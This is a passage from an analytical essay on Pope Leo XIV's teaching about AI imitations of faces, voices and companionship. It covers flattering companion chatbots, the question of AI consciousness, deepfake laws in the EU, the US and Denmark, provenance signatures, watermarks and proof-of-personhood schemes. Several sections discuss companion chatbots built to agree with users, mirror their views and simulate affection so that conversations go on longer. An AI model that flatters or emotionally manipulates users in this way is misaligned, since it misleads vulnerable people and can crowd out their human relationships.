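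The conflict doesn't defeat Leo's argument, because a chatbot's behavior depends on what its makers and operators want. A campaign will instruct its chatbot to disagree with users, whereas a company that earns money from long conversations has a motive to make its chatbot agreeable. Leo can say that the user doesn't encounter another person's point of view in either case, since the same chatbot could argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next. A debater may also argue both sides, but she still has opinions of her own.

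The problem lies as much in how people build and use chatbots as in the chatbots themselves. A user could ask for blunt criticism and get it. Someone prejudiced against Muslims might ask a chatbot what Muslims believe, learn that he was mistaken, and then talk to his Muslim neighbour for the first time. Leo's metaphor fits companions that flatter their users, but he would need more evidence to extend it to every chatbot.

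He would also have to consider people who have few others to meet. A man who is housebound, or too anxious to make a telephone call, may have only a chatbot to talk to. If so, talking to it isn't a loss, because it doesn't replace any human company.

### When the care helps

In the January message, Leo concedes only that imitated feeling can be entertaining. In paragraphs 99 and 100 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he goes further and grants that simulated care can be "genuinely helpful". He also shifts his emphasis from the danger of mistaking a machine for a person to the danger of losing the desire for human bonds.

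This argument is better than the one in January because it allows for the housebound man and doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. It also treats the help a companion gives as part of the danger. People quickly give up a companion that does them no good, but they may come to rely on one that comforts them at once and never needs comfort in return.

The claim is a prediction about what people will want, so evidence could support or undermine it. Loneliness is the obvious thing to measure, but the results could be misleading. Suppose a woman uses an artificial companion for a year and reports feeling less lonely. The companion may have given her the confidence to join a walking group, or it may have satisfied her enough that she stopped looking for friends, which is what Leo fears. Her answers to a loneliness questionnaire would look the same in either case.

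A useful study would randomly assign lonely people to an AI companion, regular visits from a volunteer, or a waiting list. Random assignment matters because lonely people are probably more likely to seek out a companion, which would skew a comparison of users with non-users. The researchers would count how often participants contacted friends, accepted invitations and made up after quarrels, and ask how much they wanted to do these things. They would then withdraw the companion and measure again some months later. If the people who had used it sought out others as much as before, or more, Leo's prediction would have failed for them. Including both a flattering companion and one that sometimes disagreed would test whether any harm comes from the companion mirroring its user.

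Even a good study of this kind would leave out children who grow up with artificial companions, for whom the prediction matters most. Adults who have had friends know what they are missing, but a child who has had an endlessly patient companion since the age of four might never develop much desire for less patient human friends. It would take decades to find out.

The indirect evidence is mixed so far. The study of young adults and AI influencers supports Leo's view that knowing the truth is not enough protection. But people do not seem to be abandoning human entertainers. In a comparison of 11,514 influencers cited by *Fast Company*, sponsored posts by humans attracted 2.7 times as much engagement as those by AI characters, and the humans earned 46 times as much.

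### If there were someone there

Leo assumes in the encyclical that AI systems have no experience. If so, a chatbot feels nothing when it writes that it is sad, it can only simulate care, and the user's affection reaches nobody. Many people who study AI would agree about today's systems, but some philosophers, including David Chalmers, leave the question open. Chalmers argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were probably not conscious but that their successors might be.

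Dennett's position is harder to defend here than Leo's. For much of his career he argued against the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings who behave exactly like conscious people but feel nothing. He thought that if nobody could ever detect a difference, there was no difference. The blogger noeticengines, in *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, finds it intriguing that the same philosopher should call language models counterfeit. Dennett could answer that they are not exactly like people, since a short chat tests only a small part of what a person can do, but that answer becomes weaker as the systems improve. Leo avoids this difficulty because he thinks a person is someone whom God has called into life, and no amount of humanlike behaviour would make a machine a person.

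If a chatbot did have experiences, "I missed you" might be true, and part of the charge of deception would no longer apply. The widower would have company in the evenings. But the chatbot's makers would have shaped it to please him and could switch it off if he stopped paying, so people would have to ask whether this arrangement wronged the chatbot as well as the widower. The problem of mirrors would remain, because a conscious companion can still reflect a person's views back to him, as a courtier paid to agree with the king does. The danger that Leo puts first in the encyclical would also remain, since the widower might still stop wanting his daughter to visit, and the chatbot's enjoyment of their talks would do little to console her.

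## Which protections does the message ask for, and do they work?

Leo XIV groups his practical requests under the three "pillars" of responsibility, cooperation and education. Most requests about faces, voices and artificial persons come under responsibility. He wants media companies to mark AI content clearly, so audiences can tell it from human work. He wants developers to be open about the design principles and moderation systems behind their models, so users know what they are agreeing to. He also wants legislators to curb "false, manipulative or misleading content" and to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots.

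Under cooperation, Pope Leo asks technology companies, lawmakers, artists, journalists and teachers to build safeguards together, but he doesn't specify any. Under education, he wants schools to teach how media and AI work, and older adults to learn this too. He also wants people to learn to protect their photographs, recordings, faces and voices, and to find out how to complain when something goes wrong.

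Leo writes that journalists and other creators should own their work. He does not call for people to own their faces, or for a ban on copies or artificial persons.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo explains why he wants laws as well as good intentions. It is "not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", he writes in paragraph 106, and he calls for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight. In paragraph 105 he adds that people must be able to identify who is responsible for a decision and for remedying the harm. He discusses manipulated images again in paragraph 132, and in paragraph 137 he treats truth as a common good. If truth belongs to everyone, a deepfake of a politician wrongs the public as well as the politician, so her consent is not enough to justify it.

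Lawmakers have already done part of what Pope Leo asks. The table covers the four measures closest to his requests, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Protects | Against | Remedy | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Anyone who sees AI content or talks to a chatbot | Mistaking it for something human or genuine | Labels and hidden marks, with fines for companies | Obvious chatbots, private use, lighter labels for art and satire | In force since 2 August 2026 |
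| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People in intimate images, genuine or fake | Publication without consent | Prison or a fine for the publisher, removal within 48 hours | Matters of public concern | In force, with the removal duty since May 2026 |
| Denmark's bill on imitations | Everyone, including foreigners | Sharing realistic imitations without consent | Removal by platforms | Satire, parody and criticism, unless seriously dangerous | Introduced on 8 October 2026 |
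| US NO FAKES Act | Everyone whose voice or likeness others could copy | Unauthorised digital replicas | Damages and removal | News, documentary, commentary, satire | A bill, which a Senate committee cleared on 18 June 2026 |

### Europe's labelling rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, comes closest to Leo's request for clear marking. Article 50 gives different duties to the companies that make AI systems and to those that use them:

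- A company that offers a chatbot has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- A company that offers a generator of text, pictures, sound or video has to mark the output in a form that software can read.
- An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake has to disclose that the result is artificial. If the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, it can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

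In 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *You Talkin' to Me* that the amendment left the transparency duties largely untouched and that they took effect on 2 August, a date that Goodwin, another law firm, confirms in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and adds that nobody has to label content published before the rules applied. It is therefore too early to tell how much the duties have changed what Europeans see.

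The Act covers artificial persons less well than deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Aitana López, the artificial model from Barcelona, doesn't resemble any existing person, so her agency may not have to label her portraits visibly unless a picture gives a false impression of a real place or event. The agency's software still has to put a hidden mark in them. The rule for chatbots doesn't apply to her paid messages if employees write them. The label that Instagram introduced in September probably gives her followers more information than the law requires.

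The disclosure duty also exempts people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't have to label it, and a label would help her very little. The Digital Omnibus instead restricts the tools used to make such pictures. *Deepfakes in der EU* (Kammer, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in June to ban AI applications for sexualised deepfakes. FEDIL describes the result as a ban on systems designed to generate intimate images without consent or images of child sexual abuse, with a grace period that ended on 2 December. Because the ban applies to the tool, it can work before anyone becomes a victim. Much will depend on how regulators treat general-purpose chatbots such as Grok.

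Leo's request about emotional attachment has fewer counterparts in law. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the companion is artificial whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. The reminders address the concern that chatbots deceive people, and the breaks do a little to address the concern that they replace human company, since they give a child a chance to seek out someone else.

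### Laws against copies

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these removal rules.

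A victim has to show only that the picture looks authentic, not that anyone believed it, so the Act addresses harm that a label doesn't remove. But it defines "intimate" by nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of the pictures that Grok made of women in bikinis. It would not cover voice clones either, because it applies only to visual material. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also object that it contains no penalty for false removal requests. A platform that has two days to decide, and risks a fine only if it leaves a picture up, will be tempted to remove lawful pictures too.

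Denmark's bill is broader. It would forbid people to share realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without that person's consent, and it would give performers further protection for their performances. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced it on 8 October 2026, after someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau that it was deeply intrusive to see her body and face manipulated, even on a satirical page, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

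The Danish bill has been delayed. The first draft set a starting date of 31 March 2026, according to an unofficial English translation, the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). A later draft moved the date to 1 July, and Stampe now hopes for the new year. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that Cyprus's parliament approved a similar right in March 2026, ahead of Denmark.

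The Danish draft would protect foreigners too, so Leo could use it against the video in which he seems to praise Ibrahim Traoré. The protection would last for 50 years after a person's death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so Billy Graham's family could object to deepfakes of him preaching new sermons. Enforcement would rely on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on illegal online content. A person would report the imitation to the platform, which could be fined if it ignored its duties. But the rules would apply only in Denmark, and the Danish Ministry of Culture concedes that people in other countries could still see a video that a platform had taken down for Danish users.

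The bill covers sharing, so it would not apply to a man who keeps a sexual deepfake of a colleague to himself. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) explains that the bill also allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The Danish think tank Justitia warned that this condition could make the rules on satire unclear, because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A member of parliament raised that concern with the minister in a question published by the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. That is reasonable for a video that can wait, but winning in court a year later would do little for a satirist whose video disappears a week before an election.

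The French criminal code forbids spreading AI content that shows a person's image or words without their consent, unless it is obviously artificial or labelled, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), an EU guide for small businesses. France made sexual deepfakes a separate offence. That makes moral sense, because a label removes most of the harm of a fake sermon but not of a fake nude.

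The NO FAKES Act would give Americans a federal right over AI replicas of their voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee cleared the bill on 18 June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026). Platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, and Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that they would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints. Monitoring could spare victims from searching for replicas themselves, but platforms would have to compare the faces and voices in users' uploads with a store of protected ones. A stalker or a police state could use software that does this to find one person's face among millions of uploads.

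### Part of the person, or property?

These measures draw on two older legal traditions. Courts in continental Europe protect a person's image and voice mainly through personality rights, which treat them as part of the person. American courts rely more on the right of publicity, which treats a likeness as property.

*Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, illustrates the first tradition. A photographer at a private clinic in Athens took two pictures of a newborn in a sterile unit without asking his parents, then offered to sell them to the family. The parents asked for the negatives, and the clinic refused. Nobody had published the pictures, and they showed nothing embarrassing. The Greek courts rejected the parents' claim, but the European court found that Greece had failed to protect the boy's private life. It called a person's image "one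 of the chief attributes of his or her personality", because it reveals the person's unique characteristics. This closely resembles Leo's opening sentence, although the judges cited no theology.

The case also answers a difficulty in some secular accounts of deepfakes. The baby had no reputation, market value or opinion about photographs, but the court held that photographing him still required his parents' consent.

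In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Midler sued, and in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a US federal appeals court ruled that she could claim damages. "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face," the judges wrote, noting that people recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone. Their reasoning was about identity, but the claim depended on her voice being widely known and on the advertiser imitating it to sell something, so an unknown woman with an equally distinctive voice would have had no such case.

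A personality right belongs to everyone, famous or not, and its holder normally can't sell it outright. Because it protects the person, it often weakens or ends at death. A property right can pass to heirs or to a company, which may have the money to sue. But if a young actor signs that right away in a bad contract, a film studio may be able to use his face for decades.

Lawmakers and courts have mixed the two. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in 2025 called the right a property right, but a living person could not transfer it, only license it for up to ten years at a time. Heirs could extend it for up to 70 years after the person's death. A German federal court ruled in 1999 that Marlene Dietrich's daughter had inherited the commercial side of her mother's personality rights.

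Denmark's bill mixes them in the opposite way. It protects everybody, whether or not their face is worth money, yet the government put it in the Copyright Act. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called this the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A question to the minister (Folketinget, 2025) raises his point that copyright traditionally helps people share creative work through licences and payment, whereas the bill is meant to stop sharing. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) also argue that copyright, which exists to encourage creation, is the wrong place to protect identity.

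The Danish government's choice has a practical advantage, since European platforms already have procedures for removing material that infringes copyright. A woman who wants a video taken down by tonight may care more about a well-tested procedure than a coherent legal theory. The longer-term risk is that once a law about works and licences covers faces, employers and platforms may start to include rights to use them in their standard contracts.

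Personality rights fit Leo's message much better than property rights do, because he treats faces and voices as sacred. People can look after a sacred thing, and perhaps lend it, but they may not sell it, and its worth doesn't depend on what anyone would pay. But a personality right still lets people decide how their own face or voice is used, whereas Leo's claim implies some limits on what they can consent to.

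French judges have occasionally applied that stricter idea. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, upheld a ban on "dwarf-tossing", a nightclub entertainment in which customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, onto a mattress. Wackenheim wanted to continue, but the court held that the spectacle violated human dignity even with his consent. He replied that the ban had put him out of work, and that his dignity came from having a job. A law that treated faces as sacred in this sense could forbid a woman to sell a sexual avatar of herself, and she could make the same reply. Leo does not ask for such a law, and a legislator can share his reverence for the face without wanting one.

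### What labels change

A label can only help people who see it, understand it and let it affect their judgement. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the last of these conditions in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments, they showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some that the video was fake. Many participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The judge in Arizona responded similarly to Christopher Pelkey's AI likeness.

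Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated a headline as less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Labeling a headline "false" lowered its rating about three times as much. Many participants assumed that the AI label meant AI had written the whole article. The study tested headlines rather than faces, but viewers could easily make the same mistake about a genuine video in which an editor had used AI only to remove background noise.

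A labelling law could make swindlers' unlabelled fakes more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried a warning, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that did not. Similarly, if honest newspapers and large companies label their AI pictures and swindlers don't, viewers may learn to trust whatever has no label.

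Leo's request still makes sense for the people he addresses it to, since a newspaper owes its readers an honest account of its pictures whatever effect that has on their beliefs. But the label "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, and readers mostly want to know whether the event happened. A label that read "This never took place" would answer that question, but an editor would have to add it because a generator can't verify what happened.

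### How provenance records work, and where they get lost

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes where the file came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a camera that supports the standard takes a photo, it calculates a hash, a short code that depends on all the picture data. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash. The camera then signs the hash, along with details such as the time and the camera model, using a secret key stored inside it.

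Anyone can check the picture with the matching public key. Software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the picture has not changed since the camera signed it. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry for each change, and an AI generator can sign a statement that it made the picture. A newspaper could then show readers a photograph's history from the camera to the page.

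The provenance record usually gets lost before a file reaches the viewer. Social media companies compress uploaded files and often discard attached data, and a screenshot is a new file without the record. In 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with its record intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

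Developers can also hide a watermark in the picture itself, as a faint pattern that software can detect even after the picture is compressed or cropped. Spanish fact-checkers found such a mark in the fake hospital pictures of Leo. The mark helped them show that the pictures were fake, but they had to suspect this before they looked for it, and by then many people had seen the pictures. Watermarks also depend on the generator, and someone who runs an open-source model on their own computer can turn the watermark off.

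A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture is true. A photographer can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a deepfake, and the camera will correctly record that it took the picture. Signing cameras can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates for its Z6III after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not taken. A record that identifies a photographer may also endanger her if she is filming soldiers in a dictatorship, so the standard lets people leave such details out.

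Provenance records therefore work best for people who want others to trust what they publish. The Vatican could sign every genuine video of Leo, and a journalist could then check a doubtful one in seconds. Signing would also help when people reject genuine images, such as the photograph of Pope Francis in the hospital chapel that conspiracy theorists called a fake. Provenance records do much less for a father who gets a phone call in a faked version of his daughter's voice, because ordinary calls don't carry them.

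The approach disadvantages people without signing equipment. If courts and newspapers come to expect a signature, they may doubt a genuine video that a villager took on an old phone. She would then have to explain why it lacks one, even if she has never heard of such signatures.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Labels for bots depend on their operators' honesty. Proof-of-personhood schemes instead let people show that they are human. The best known is World, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A volunteer looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs her irises. Software turns the pattern into a numerical code and checks that nobody with the same code has already joined. She then gets a digital credential on her phone. When a website asks for it, she can prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one, using a cryptographic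 method called a zero-knowledge proof.

The check for duplicates needs a very low error rate because the software compares every newcomer with everybody already enrolled. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons and ten million people have joined, a newcomer will match about ten of them by mistake. The error rate has to be about one in a billion for the system to turn away only one honest newcomer in a hundred (10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.01). Faces resemble one another too much for this, as the pairs of unrelated doubles suggest, so World's designers chose the iris.

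In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data, and that December a Bavarian regulator ordered changes to its deletion procedures. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. People can't replace their irises after a leak as they would a password. World also gave volunteers cryptocurrency, and a poor person who accepts a scan in return for a week's wages has not consented very freely.

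*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes schemes that need no eye scans. A government office could check people's existing documents and issue one credential per person, designed so that neither the office nor the websites could link that person's activities. This would instead create difficulties for people without documents and for people with good reason to fear their government. Having several competing issuers would reduce that danger, but each additional issuer would also let everyone have one more account.

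Even a perfect scheme would prove only that a human once obtained the credential. That person could rent it to a company that runs bots, or paste a chatbot's replies under their own name. The staff who write as Aitana would all pass. Limiting each person to one account would still hinder someone who wants to pose as a thousand local mothers opposing a bypass.

These schemes fit awkwardly with Leo's message. They protect encounters between people by measuring a part of the body, which doesn't show who someone is. Levinas would have classed this measurement with the facts in a passport. A person who can't or won't undergo the check would look like a bot to other users. If Leo is right that everyone's worth doesn't depend on what their body can do, no website should treat unverified visitors as if they had no worth.

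### Who has to be careful?

Leo hopes that education will help people resist deception, and some evidence supports him. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment* (2020), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, tested Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians, but had no effect in a mostly rural sample in northern India. So the people left behind by rapid change, whom Leo especially wants to reach, may need more than a list of tips.

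General warnings about deepfakes can backfire. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help them spot manipulated videos, and it made them more likely to think that videos were fake, including genuine ones. Practice on particular faults in artificial faces works better, as Guo and colleagues found, but the faults change with each new generator. Lessons in checking a source should stay useful for longer, because viewers can check which news organisations have confirmed a video without finding a fault in the picture.

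Critics' more basic objection is that Leo's advice to protect one's own image and voice requires the possible victim to change her behaviour but places no demand on the man who copies her. If someone misuses her picture, people may also tell her she should not have posted it. She can't follow the advice completely anyway, because friends, employers and schools also publish pictures of her.

This objection applies only partly to Leo's message. He puts responsibility first among the pillars, addresses companies and legislators before he turns to education, and wants people to know how to complain as well as how to protect themselves. But he never speaks directly to those who make deepfakes, though his phrase about educating people "to use AI intentionally" could include teaching them not to make them. In countries where one child in every classroom has been the subject of a sexual deepfake,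 some of the makers are probably classmates, so lessons should address the boys' behavior before telling girls to keep their accounts private.

Complaint procedures can also shift the burden to the victim, who under the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Denmark's bill usually has to find the picture, report it and watch for new copies. The Vatican's own communications staff could not keep up with the fake videos of Leo, so a fifteen-year-old has little chance. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, reduces the work. An adult selects an intimate picture on her own device, which calculates a hash and sends only the hash, not the picture. Participating companies then block matching uploads. Unlike the hash in a provenance record, this one changes little when someone resizes the picture, so the companies can also recognise near copies. The hash won't match a new fake made from the same photograph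 of her face, and the service works only on platforms that have joined.

A fair division of the work would give each party what it can do most easily. A company can stop its generator from undressing anyone, whereas millions of women would otherwise have to guard every photograph. A platform can search for copies of a picture without any effort from its subject. Families would do what nobody else can do for them, and some of that is easy. In December 2024 the FBI advised relatives to agree on a secret word as a defence against cloned voices. A father who gets a frightened call from his daughter can ask for the word, even if he can't tell her voice from a machine's. This is free and doesn't require anyone to hide. But it protects him only because he no longer trusts her voice as proof that she is there, and Leo wanted to preserve that trust.
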